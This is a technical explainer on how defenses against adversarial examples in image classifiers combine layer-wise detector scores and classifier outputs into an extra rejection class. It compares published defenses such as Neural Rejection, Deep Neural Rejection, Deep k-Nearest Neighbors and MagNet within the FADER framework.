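# Combining adversarial-example detectors with a classifier's predictions through a rejection class

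## Adversarial examples, detectors and the option to reject

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and an ordinary network outputs a class even when the picture shows something that is not on its list. This becomes a security problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Some defenses leave the trained network unchanged and add detectors, separate models that score an input using the numbers the network computes while processing it. The system then needs a rule that combines the network's scores and the detectors' scores into one decision, either a class or a rejection of the input. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form of this rule and recasts eight earlier defenses as special cases of it.

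### The classifier and its layers

A classifier takes in d numbers and outputs c scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. For the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, one value for each color channel of each pixel, and c is 10. The undefended classifier is the trained network before anyone adds a defense. It is written as a function f, whose output y is the list of c scores.

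The network has m layers between input and output. The first layer, h₁, turns the input x into a new list of numbers, the second turns that list into another, and so on up to hₘ. The output of layer j, written zⱼ, is the network's internal representation of x at that layer. Early layers tend to respond to simple things such as edges, and later ones to whole objects. Two photographs of the same cup in different light can therefore be far apart as pixels but close together in a late layer. Detectors use these representations because distances between them reflect content better than distances between raw images do.

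### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give an example of a network that labeled a photograph of a hammerhead shark a scuba diver after nearly invisible changes to the image. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, attacked the vision system of the iCub humanoid research robot by altering an image of laundry detergent until the system labeled it a cup. They also computed a version that changes only the pixels of the detergent's label. An attacker could in principle print that altered label as a sticker, though the researchers did not make one.

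Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so attackers search for the right change. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from the original image. At each step, it computes how each pixel value affects the network's error and moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the error. If the result is too far from the original, the method replaces it with the nearest permitted image before the next step.

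The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The changes it permits depend on the norm, which is the way of measuring a change's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest shift in any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

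Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, test their defense with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 3.0 in ℓ2. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ budget lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 therefore permits every change the ℓ∞ budget permits and many more, so a robustness figure means little unless its norm and budget ε are also given.

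No defense can hold at every perturbation budget ε. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker with a large enough budget can replace the image with a genuine one of another class. The useful question is therefore how large ε must be before the defense breaks.

### Making the classifier robust, or attaching something to it

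Defenses fall into two broad families. One makes the classifier itself harder to mislead, usually through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This takes a lot of computation because every round of training needs new attacks. The protection may also depend on the kind of attack used in training, and accuracy on ordinary inputs can fall.

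The experiments of Vashagh and Razavi-Far give a rough idea of how much adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. They copied a trained classifier and trained the copy further, partly on adversarial examples, so that it could check the original's predictions. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the original was right 93.0% of the time and the copy 85.7%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the original was right 96.7% of the time and the copy 93.2%. Some of the gap may come from the smaller set of images used in the second round of training. The original network still made the predictions, so only the checking model lost accuracy. However, the combined system rejected about 5% of unperturbed inputs, a false rejection rate the researchers had aimed for when they set their thresholds.

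The other family detects suspicious inputs and rejects them. It leaves f unchanged, so f keeps its accuracy on the inputs the system accepts, and the owner does not have to retrain it. Retraining was hardly practical on the iCub, a robot with limited hardware that keeps learning new objects. Its designers therefore used a ready-made network to compute representations and retrained only a light classifier on top, where Melis and colleagues could add their defense. Some detectors, including the one that Sotgiu and colleagues built, also train on ordinary data alone, without adversarial examples.

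A drawback of attaching a detector to a classifier is that the detector depends on that particular network. If the owner replaces the classifier, the new network's representations differ in length and distribution, so the old detector can't use them. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem by training an adapter that converts the new representations into a form the old detector can use.

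### Where adversarial inputs land

Most detectors of this kind assume that adversarial inputs lie away from the training data in some representation. The usual argument for this assumption starts from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data occupy a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) inside the space of possible inputs. Photographs, for example, are a tiny subset of the possible arrangements of 3,072 pixel values, nearly all of which look like static. If an attack pushes an image off that surface, a detector can measure the image's distance from the surface and reject it.

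The distance cannot be measured between pixels, because an adversarial image is made to be very close to a real one. Bendale and Boult therefore asked whether the network has a layer in which such images become outliers. An experiment by Melis and colleagues gives some reason to expect one. They shifted training images by an ℓ2 distance of 10, once in a random direction and once in an adversarial one, and measured how far the representation moved in a late layer. Random shifts moved it by 0.022 on average, while adversarial shifts moved it by 2.386, about a hundred times as far.

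A large movement may equally carry the image into empty space or into the middle of another class. Melis and colleagues separate the two outcomes. They use the term blind-spot for adversarial examples that end up in a region with few training points, where the classifier outputs a class only because it must assign one to every input. Indistinguishable examples end up among the training points of the wrong class. No model that uses only this representation can tell them apart from the real members of that class, so the only remedy is a different representation.

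In the iCub experiments, the classifier with a reject option did even better on slightly perturbed images than on clean ones, probably because the perturbed images fell straight into blind spots. With larger perturbations, the images moved into the target class and rejection stopped helping. Sotgiu and colleagues wrote that even small perturbations can make adversarial examples indistinguishable from the target class at the last layer. They therefore inspected several layers, in the hope that an input that looks ordinary at the last layer would still look odd at an earlier one.

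How badly the last layer fails depends on which classes the attacker chooses. Bendale and Boult rejected the hammerhead labeled as a scuba diver because the scores for related classes (other sharks, whales, large fish) did not match the pattern of a real diver photograph. They conceded that a hammerhead altered to pass for a great white shark would get through, because the two patterns are too alike. They argued that an attacker who wants to avoid rejection must also keep the relative scores of all 999 other classes plausible, which leaves far fewer usable images. The argument is sensible, but they did not test it systematically. They left adversarial images out of their experiments because, they said, the result would mostly reflect which pairs of classes they had picked.

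### Scoring an input by its closeness to stored examples

A detector built on distance needs a score that is high near the training data and low elsewhere. Many of the defenses in this line use a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Such a machine keeps some of the training points as prototypes, stored reference points with which it compares every new input. In SVM terminology these are the support vectors. There is usually one machine per class. Up to notation, the journal version of the framework paper, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2022), in *FADER*, gives the score of a representation z as

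s(z) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖z − pᵢ‖²)

Here pᵢ is a prototype, ‖z − pᵢ‖ is its ℓ2 distance from the input, and γ sets how quickly closeness fades. Training determines the weights wᵢ and the constant b. Prototypes from the class in question generally have positive weights and prototypes from other classes negative ones. (The paper places the sum inside a sign function, which would leave only a yes or no. Rejection by threshold needs the value underneath.)

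The exponential is 1 when the input coincides with the prototype. With γ = 1, it falls to 0.37 at distance 1, 0.018 at distance 2 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. Suppose a class has a single prototype with weight 1, and b is −0.5. An input at distance 0.5 scores 0.78 − 0.5 = 0.28. An input at distance 1 scores −0.13, and the score approaches −0.5 as the distance grows. Melis and colleagues accept the winning class only if its score is above zero, so the system would accept the nearer input and reject the other, provided no other class scored above zero.

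Far from every prototype, all the exponentials vanish and only the constant b remains. If b is negative for every class, the rule therefore rejects any input that is far enough away. If b were +0.1 for even one class, the rule would accept inputs at any distance.

Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, introduced the term compact abating probability for models in which the probability of belonging to a class decreases as a point moves from known data toward open space. An RBF machine behaves this way over large distances, but its score for a class can rise for a while as a point moves away from a rival class's prototypes, because this shrinks a negative term in the score. The softmax function, the usual output stage of a neural network, lacks this property. It converts the last layer's scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another,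 so an input far from all training data can still get a probability near 1 if one score is much larger than the rest.

An RBF machine compares each input with its prototypes, so its running time grows with the number of prototypes, which grows roughly in line with the size of the training set. FADER was designed mainly to solve this problem. It replaces the support vector machines with small networks of the same exponential units, and the designer fixes the number of units in advance.

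### The reject option before adversarial examples

Letting a classifier abstain is a much older idea than adversarial-example detection. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. In the modern notation of *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025), the set of labels includes an extra label for "rejected", which the system uses when the largest class probability is below a threshold.

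Chow's rule suits inputs that sit between two classes, such as a smudged character that could be a 3 or an 8. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call rejecting such inputs ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, which applies to inputs unlike anything in the training data. Adversarial-example detectors mostly perform novelty rejection. A threshold on the network's confidence would miss many attacks, because a successful adversarial example often gets a wrong label with high confidence. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) point out more generally that a system can be confident about an unknown input, and they judged the techniques of the time insufficient for deep networks even without an attacker.

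Novelty rejection has its own research field, open-set recognition, which studies classifiers that will meet classes absent from their training. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, a method from this field, already has the same basic structure as the later defenses. For each class, it stores the average last-layer scores of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a statistical curve to the largest distances from that average to estimate how far from it a genuine member of the class can be. When a new image arrives, OpenMax lowers the scores of the ten highest-scoring classes according to how far the image is from their averages. It adds the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown", so a network with 1,000 classes produces 1,001 probabilities.

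The designer decides what happens after a rejection. The iCub could ask a person to label the object. Bendale and Boult slightly blurred the rejected hammerhead image and ran it through the system again, which then accepted it as a hammerhead with probability 0.79.

### From layers to c+1 scores

In the framework of Crecchi and colleagues, the undefended classifier f maps an input x to c class scores y. At each of k chosen layers, a layer detector φⱼ, such as a set of RBF machines, takes the representation zⱼ and returns its own c scores, one for each class. Each detector's scores form one row of the score matrix S. A multilayer combiner σ turns S into a single detector output o; if the defense inspects only one layer, σ is the identity function. The final combiner ω merges y and o into c+1 scores, the last of which belongs to the rejection class. The system rejects the input if that score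 is the highest, and otherwise outputs the class with the highest score.

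## How scores from several layers become one detector output

In the published version of FADER, Crecchi and colleagues treat each of the c scores from a layer detector φⱼ as the probability, based on that layer alone, that the input belongs to a particular class. The scores are not strictly probabilities, since an RBF machine's scores can be negative and need not add up to 1. No later step requires them to add up to 1.

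With k inspected layers and c classes, the score matrix S holds k·c numbers, which the multilayer combiner σ turns into the detector output o. This output can be either c scores, one per class, or a single score for how anomalous the input looks. The sizes below are for the CIFAR-10 experiments of Crecchi and colleagues, who inspected three layers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size | On CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
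| zⱼ | representation at layer j | differs by layer | 4,096, 2,048 and 512 |
| sⱼ = φⱼ(zⱼ) | scores from layer j | c | 10 |
| S | all layer scores | k × c | 3 × 10 |
| o = σ(S) | detector output | c or 1 | 10 |
| ω(y, o) | final scores | c + 1 | 11 |

The layer detectors reduce 6,656 numbers to 30, and σ receives only those 30. If a layer detector misses something unusual in its representation, σ cannot recover it.

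In their preprint, Crecchi and colleagues describe how σ should combine the layer scores. For an unperturbed input of class t, every layer detector should score t near 1 and the other classes near 0, and σ should then give t a high output. When the layer scores are low or unreliable, σ should give every class a low output, which leads to a rejection.

Notation varies between papers. Sotgiu and colleagues use φ for the network's own layers, numbered backward from the output. Sotgiu's later thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023), uses g for the layer detector and keeps σ and ω.

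### One layer and the identity combiner

When k = 1, S has only one row, so σ is the identity function and returns that row unchanged. In the preprint's notation, a detector at layer i has S = [sᵢ] and o = σ(S) = sᵢ.

Neural Rejection (NR), the defense that Melis and colleagues built for the iCub, is the standard case. It has one RBF machine per class, trained to separate that class from the others, and every machine uses the 4,096 values from the network's second-to-last layer. The larger of the two iCub test sets had 28 classes, so S is one row of 28 scores and o is that same row.

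Kernel density estimation is another. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measure how crowded the region around an input is in the last hidden layer. Their estimate for class t is

K(x, t) = Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / w²)

where the sum runs over the training points zᵢ of class t and w sets the width of the kernel. This resembles the score of an RBF machine in which every training point of the class is a prototype with weight 1 and the other classes contribute nothing. The detector computes K for the class that the network predicts and treats a low value as a warning. On CIFAR-10, the density of an adversarial image was lower than that of its original in 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack. Since only one layer is involved, o is simply this density.

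In a single-layer defense, the identity replaces σ, but the final combiner ω remains. The sources can obscure this because they often call σ "the combiner" and say that single-layer defenses need none. Suppose NR has three classes and o = (−0.4, −0.2, −0.7). Taking the maximum alone would select the second class, and it would always select some class because there is one score per class and none for rejection. The system can reject only because ω compares the maximum with a threshold, which in NR is zero by default.

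### What a second layer can change

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and an attacker has altered an image of A. An early layer's detector returns scores of (0.6, 0.2, 0.1), and the last layer's returns (0.1, 0.5, 0.2). The system accepts a class only if its score exceeds 0.45.

A defense that inspects only the last layer has o = (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), and the system accepts the wrong class, B. If the defense inspects both layers and σ averages their scores, o = (0.35, 0.35, 0.15). No class scores above 0.45, so the system rejects the image.

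The mean is only an illustration, and it can do worse than the identity on the last layer. For example, an unperturbed but badly lit image of A might have scores of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) at the early layer and (0.55, 0.1, 0.1) at the last. The identity on the last layer accepts A at 0.55, but the mean gives A only 0.425, so the system rejects a harmless image. The mean can also accept an attack. If the wrong class B scores 0.4 at the last layer and 0.6 at the early layer, the identity on the last layer rejects the input, but the mean accepts it at 0.5.

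A fixed average gives every layer equal weight and discards the information about which layer produced each score. Most actual designs try to improve on one of these two points.

### A second support vector machine

Deep Neural Rejection (DNR) applies the kind of detector used in NR to each of three layers. Sotgiu and colleagues concatenate the three lists of scores and train another RBF machine to predict the true class from them. This machine's c scores are the detector output o.

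Like the detectors at the layers, σ is an RBF machine because its scores fall as an input moves away from the training data. For σ, that distance is between patterns of layer scores, so it can give an input low support when those scores form an unfamiliar combination, even if each layer's scores would look ordinary alone.

The example above shows the effect. Suppose σ has one prototype per class, each with weight 1, no constant term and γ = 1. The prototype for A is the pattern in which both layers return (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), and the prototype for B has (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) at both layers. The attacked image is at a squared distance of 0.43 from each, so both classes get exp(−0.43) = 0.65. The badly lit image is at a squared distance of 0.14 from A's pattern and 0.59 from B's, which gives A 0.87 and B 0.55. With a threshold of 0.75, the system rejects the attacked image and accepts the harmless one.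 The old threshold of 0.45 would be useless here, because changing σ changes the scale of o. (The prototypes and the threshold suit the example; real score patterns are far more scattered.)

If σ is trained on the layer machines' scores for their own training images, the scores of ordinary new images could later look like outliers. A machine usually does better on images it was trained on. In an RBF machine, for example, a training image that has become a prototype is at distance zero from itself, so its own exponential takes its full value of 1. A new image rarely matches a prototype exactly, so its exponentials are usually all below 1. σ would therefore learn from cleaner scores than new images produce.

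Sotgiu and colleagues avoid this with stacked generalization, a standard method for training one model on the outputs of others. They use 10,000 training images per run and proceed as follows:

1. They divide the images into three folds of about 3,333 each.
2. They train the layer machines on two of the folds and use them to score the third.
3. They repeat this until each fold has been the held-out one, so that every image has scores from machines that never trained on it.
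4. They join the held-out scores from the three layers into one list of 30 numbers per image and train σ on the 10,000 lists.

The networks are trained on a separate set of images, 30,000 handwritten digits for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. The layer machines therefore do not learn from representations of images that the network has already fitted.

A σ of this kind can be large. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Crecchi and colleagues, DNR's combiner had 10,000 prototypes, as many as there were training images, so it had to compare each new input's 30 scores with 10,000 stored lists of 30 scores. FADER replaces this combiner, too, with a small RBF network.

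DNR's structure does not require support vector machines. SecML, an open-source library that includes the defense, accepts any multiclass classifier as a layer detector or combiner, according to its tutorial *Deep Neural Rejection*. The tutorial first sets the rejection threshold to −1,000, low enough to accept practically everything, then trains φ and σ, and then computes the real threshold.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio, 2019) also trains a combiner σ across layers, but with a yes-or-no output. Each layer's detector compresses the representation to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps nearby points close together, and then estimates a density for every class. The combiner classifies the input from the trend in these scores from layer to layer. In the paper's digit example, the correct class scores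 above 0.5 at every layer for the natural image, but for the adversarial version its score falls to just above zero and mixes with those of the other classes. When σ detects an attack, the system replaces the network's label with the extra class. Under attacks not designed to evade the detector, the digit classifier's average accuracy stayed above 0.8 with this defense and fell almost to zero without it.

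### Counting neighbors and testing the count

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses a σ with no trained weights. At each layer, the detector finds the k training images (75 in the experiments) whose representations are most similar to the input's and records their labels. σ then works in two steps.

The method first counts the neighbors, across all layers, whose labels differ from each candidate class. This count is the input's nonconformity with that class. With three layers there are 225 neighbors. If 200 of them are 3s and 25 are 8s, the nonconformity is 25 for "3" and 200 for "8".

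Second, σ compares each total with totals from a calibration set of labeled images not used in training. Papernot and McDaniel held out 750 such images for MNIST and computed each one's nonconformity with its true class. The p-value of a candidate class is the share of calibration images whose total is at least as high as the input's total for that class. If 300 of the 750 have a total of 25 or more, "3" gets a p-value of 300/750 = 0.4. If none reaches 200, "8" gets a p-value of 0. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that evaluate a new case by ranking it among earlier ones.

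The output o is the list of c p-values. The class with the highest p-value becomes the prediction, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. Unlike softmax probabilities, which must add up to 1, these p-values can all be close to zero, and it is natural to reject an input when they are. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier images of letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's average softmax confidence was 33%.

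The size of the calibration set limits the resolution of the p-values. With 750 images, the smallest nonzero p-value is 1/750, or about 0.0013, so σ cannot distinguish a one-in-a-thousand input from a one-in-a-million input.

The labels from σ were correct for 99.1% of unperturbed digits, compared with 99.2% for the network. Two attacks aimed only at the network each reduced its accuracy to 0.7%. The labels from σ were still correct for 94.4% of digits after the attack that searches for very small changes, but for only 16.8% after the attack that takes many steps and allows fairly large changes. After a small change, most neighbors at the early layers probably still belong to the original class and can outvote the last layer. A larger change moves the input further at more layers.

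Adding up the counts also discards which layers the disagreeing neighbors came from. Seventy-five disagreeing neighbors raise the total by the same amount whether they are spread evenly over three layers or make up the entire neighborhood at the last one. The second pattern is much more unusual if nearly all neighbors at the last layer usually agree for ordinary images.

### Weights learned by logistic regression

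Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, let data decide how much each layer counts. At each layer they compute the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the average of the nearest class. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The layer score Mⱼ is the squared distance with a minus sign, so a high score means a normal-looking input. The combiner is a weighted sum,

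o = v₁M₁ + v₂M₂ + … + vₖMₖ

and logistic regression on a validation set sets the weights vⱼ. A layer that does not help should end up with a weight near zero, so adding it does little harm.

"A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks" tests how much the extra layers contribute. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it measures how many house-number photographs the detector catches while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The detector caught 54.5% using only the final layer and 91.5% using all layers. When each input was also adjusted slightly before scoring, the figures were 92.3% and 96.4%, so combining layers added much less. These results are for photographs of a different kind from the training images, not for adversarial examples.

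ENAD, which Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, introduced, extends the idea to several kinds of detector. It applies three detectors to four layers each, which gives 12 scores:

- the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues;
- the score of a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that ordinary data occupy;
- an estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances to an input's nearest neighbors to judge how many dimensions the data around it have.

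A logistic regression turns the 12 scores e₁ to e₁₂ into a probability that the input is adversarial:

o = 1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁e₁ + … + β₁₂e₁₂))

A low score from either of the first two detectors suggests an attack, while for the third a high score does. Regression accounts for this by giving the third detector's weight the opposite sign from the other two. Fitting the weights requires examples labeled as adversarial or benign, so someone has to generate attacks beforehand.

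ENAD's lead over other detectors depended heavily on training with the same attack used in testing. Craighero and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random benign one; 50% is no better than a coin flip. When ENAD was trained and tested on the same attack, it had the best area in 22 of 24 combinations of network, data and attack, including one tie. When the researchers fitted everything on the fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step attack, and tested on three other attacks, ENAD had the best area in only 7 of 18 combinations. The one-class machine alone did better than ENAD on all six combinations that used house numbers.

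In the worst case, on CIFAR-100 images, ENAD fell from 99.5% to 60.3% when the test attack was a repeated version of the one-step attack it had trained on. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 98.1%. The dimensionality detector scored 31.5%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so its fitted weights ranked many images the wrong way round. ENAD probably did badly because it gave those scores too much weight. Middle layers were the most useful against the one-step attack, while the last layer was the most useful against the repeated one. Weights that suit one attack can therefore be wrong for another, which is a serious weakness in a σ when attackers choose their own methods.

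### Putting the layers on a common scale first

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) avoids fitted weights by normalizing each layer's score before combining the scores. A raw deviation of 20 might be common at one layer and very rare at another, so adding raw scores mixes different scales. The method replaces each score with a p-value, the share of ordinary inputs that deviate at least as much at that layer. For ordinary inputs, these p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, so a low p-value means the same thing at any layer.

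Fisher's method and the harmonic mean method have both been tested for merging the layers' p-values into one score. Fisher's method adds their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the p-values. The harmonic mean method adds their reciprocals. Suppose three layers give 0.4, 0.3 and 0.001. The plain mean is 0.23, which looks unremarkable even though the third layer's result is extremely unusual. The product is 0.00012. If the layers were independent, an ordinary input would produce a product this small about 6 times in 1,000. The reciprocals add up to about 1,006, nearly all of it from the third layer, so one very unusual layer is enough to flag the input.

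Fisher's method assumes independent tests, but each layer computes its representation from the one before. If two layers nearly duplicate each other, multiplying their p-values counts the same evidence twice. The harmonic mean method is meant for dependent tests. Setting the threshold on ordinary data also corrects much of the error, because the threshold then depends on the combined score's observed distribution rather than on the formula for independent tests.

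Raghuram and colleagues add a comparison between classes. An adversarial image made from a cat and labeled "dog" should look odd among inputs that the network labels as dogs, but fairly typical of cats. They therefore compute one merged p-value for the predicted class and one for each possible true class. The output is

o = log(highest p-value among the other classes / p-value for the predicted class)

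A correctly classified image gets a low o because it fits the predicted class and no other. An adversarial image gets a high o. An unaltered image that the network misclassifies falls in between, since it looks typical both of its true class and of the inputs that receive the predicted label.

This design needs no adversarial examples for training.

### Cases that strain the definition

Several of these detectors do not return c scores per layer. The Mahalanobis detector returns one number per layer, so its S has k rows and one column. The published definition of φ calls for c scores, so it does not strictly cover this case, though the definition of o allows a single number. The simplest fix is to let φ return either c scores or one. In the single-layer case, S then contains one number, which the identity passes on as before.

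Feinman and colleagues' density detector fits either description. It could compute a density for each of the c classes, so S is a full row and the final combiner selects the entry for the predicted class. It could instead receive the predicted class and return only that class's density. Both versions make the same decisions, but the second uses information from the network's output that φ and σ do not formally receive. The same is true of Raghuram and colleagues' class comparison.

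An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains one on normal examples and uses the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, to estimate distance from ordinary data. A high error is therefore suspicious, so a rule that accepts scores above a threshold would accept the wrong inputs. If an ordinary image has an error of 0.02, an attacked one has 0.30, and the threshold is 0.1, the rule would accept the attacked image and reject the ordinary one. The designer can reverse the comparison in ω or have φ return the negative of the error, and σ remains the identity in both cases. If σ averages scores from several detectors, the scores must all rise with suspicion or all fall with it, or suspicious scores from different detectors will cancel out.

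A detector that inspects a single layer can also use a σ other than the identity. If Deep k-Nearest Neighbors inspected one layer, σ would still turn the neighbor counts into p-values. This changes little, because a higher count of disagreeing neighbors never leads to a higher p-value and the conversion is the same for every class. Apart from ties, a suitable upper limit on the counts would give the same decisions. A support vector machine trained on NR's c scores could make decisions that no threshold on the original scores reproduces. For example, it could learn that genuine trucks usually get a fairly high score for "car" as well, and give less support to a truck image without one.

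Feinman and colleagues built a similar detector. It inspects only one hidden layer, but its σ is a logistic regression trained on two scores, the density and the network's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by running each input 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and recording how much the outputs varied. The two scores complement each other well. In one attack on CIFAR-10 that continued far past the point of misclassification, uncertainty rose above that of the original image in only 4% of cases, while density fell in 99%.

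### FADER's table of defenses

Crecchi and colleagues sort eight defenses by their choice of φ and σ, including two not yet discussed. Metzen and colleagues attach a small neural network to a layer and train it to tell genuine inputs from adversarial ones. Fortified Networks, by Lamb and colleagues, place autoencoders between the classifier's layers. A dash means the defense needs no combiner, so σ is the identity.

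| Defense | φ | σ | Adversarial examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Rejection | RBF support vector machine | – | no |
| Kernel density estimation | density estimate | – | no |
| Metzen's subnetwork | neural network | – | yes |
| Fortified Networks | autoencoder | – | no |
| MagNet | autoencoder | – | yes |
| t-SNE detector | t-SNE and density estimate | support vector machine | yes |
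| Deep Neural Rejection | RBF support vector machine | RBF support vector machine | no |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | nearest neighbors | statistical test | no |

Two rows need correcting or qualifying. The entry for kernel density estimation describes the version that uses density alone. Feinman and colleagues' combined version has a trained σ and uses adversarial examples, because the regression needs them. The "yes" for MagNet conflicts with Meng and Chen's account, in which the detector models only normal examples so that it needs no adversarial ones. They also found it useful to run two detectors that measure reconstruction error in different norms. Merging the two results requires a simple σ, such as rejecting an input if either error is too high.

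The dashes also stand for two kinds of output. NR's o contains a score for every class, so it can be used both to predict the class and to decide whether to reject the input. A reconstruction error can only be used to flag an input, so the class label has to come from the undefended classifier.

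## How detector output and class predictions become c+1 scores

The final combiner ω takes the undefended classifier's c scores, y, and the detector output, o, and returns c+1 scores. In their preprint, Crecchi and colleagues give a formula for it, which they present as fully general:

ω(y, o, θ) = [o + α·y; θ]

The semicolon appends the rejection threshold θ to the list as the score of the rejection class. Each of the first c entries is the detector's score for a class plus α times the classifier's score for that class, with the same classifier weight α for every class. At α = 0 the classifier has no influence, and as α grows its scores count for more relative to the detector's. The system chooses the class with the highest of the c+1 scores, so it rejects the input if θ is the highest.

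Consider again the attacked image of class A, for which averaging two layer detectors gave o = (0.35, 0.35, 0.15), with a threshold of 0.45. At α = 0, ω returns

[0.35, 0.35, 0.15; 0.45]

The last entry is the highest, so the system rejects the image. With α at zero, it does so even if the classifier gives class B a probability of 0.99. For a clear photograph of A with o = (0.80, 0.10, 0.05), ω returns [0.80, 0.10, 0.05; 0.45] and the system outputs A.

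### A threshold written as a class

When the rejection class has a constant score, it is equivalent to a threshold on the other scores. Sotgiu and colleagues give both versions for DNR. The first rejects an input if the highest of the class scores s₁ to s_c is not above θ. The second adds a rejection score s₀ = θ and picks the class with the highest score from s₀ to s_c. The two rules make the same decisions as long as the second also rejects when the highest class score equals θ. NR's rule is the same with θ = 0.

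The constant does not depend on the input, so the system can reject an input only if all its class scores are low. This works well for RBF machines but much less well for softmax probabilities. With ten classes, the highest softmax probability is always at least 0.1, so a threshold below 0.1 would never reject anything. Some defenses instead learn a rejection score that varies with the input, which requires a different kind of training.

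### Where the label comes from

Crecchi and colleagues note in the preprint that α is zero in every defense they analyzed, so the undefended classifier's predictions do not affect the final label. This is true of NR, in which Melis and colleagues use the RBF machines for both classification and rejection. It is also true of DNR, where the label comes from the combining support vector machine, and of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, where it comes from the p-values.

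The journal version contains neither the formula nor the remark. In it, Crecchi and colleagues describe ω only as a function from y and o to c+1 scores. This description has to cover both a single anomaly score and a list of c scores.

The formula does not work when o is a single score. With α = 0, it gives [o; θ], which has two entries instead of c+1. Copying o into all c places gives every class the same score. A tiny positive α would break the tie, but only by favoring the classifier's top class. Since a single score cannot identify a class, the label has to come from the undefended classifier.

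Such defenses actually work as a gate, outputting the classifier's class unless the detector rejects the input. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state this rule in general form in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. The system returns the classifier's output f(x) if a certainty score M(x) is at least t, and "don't know" otherwise. The score can come from a separate model or from a statistic.

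Feinman and colleagues compute the density only after the network has predicted a class, and none of their detectors outputs a class.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) freeze the trained classifier's weights and use a subnetwork that outputs a single number, the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. They note that detecting an adversarial input does not directly recover its correct class. A detection can trigger a fallback, such as asking a person to check someone's identity when a face recognition system raises an alarm.

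*MagNet* has a more complicated gate, with several detectors, and rejects an input if any of them flags it. Otherwise, an autoencoder rebuilds the image, a step intended to remove small adversarial changes, and the classifier labels the rebuilt version. The label is therefore f(ae(x)), where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output, and may differ from f(x). The classifier also affects rejection, because one detector compares the probabilities in f(x) with those in f(ae(x)) and flags the input if they differ too much. Meng and Chen added this detector because the two sets of probabilities can differ a great deal even when the rebuilt image looks almost the same as the original.

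The t-SNE detector keeps the network's label unless it detects an attack, and Fortified Networks take their label from the network that contains the autoencoders. By this count, the preprint's remark is wrong about five of the eight defenses. The weaker claim that none of the eight adds the classifier's scores to the detector's would be correct.

The combined system's accuracy on accepted inputs also depends on whether the classifier or the detector supplies the label. The classifier keeps its accuracy on these inputs only if the detector passes them on unchanged. If the detector supplies the label, the system has the detector's accuracy instead. The difference can be small, as it was for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on unperturbed digits.

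Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish gates with a separated rejector from gates with a dependent one. *MagNet*'s reconstruction-error detector is separated because it doesn't use the classifier, so the owner can train the two in either order. Feinman and colleagues' density detector is dependent, so the owner has to train the classifier first.

### The gate as c+1 scores

A gate also fits the c+1 format, but its last entry can no longer be constant. Let max y be the classifier's highest score, and let o be a single detector score that is high for ordinary inputs. Then

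ω(y, o, θ) = [y; max y + θ − o]

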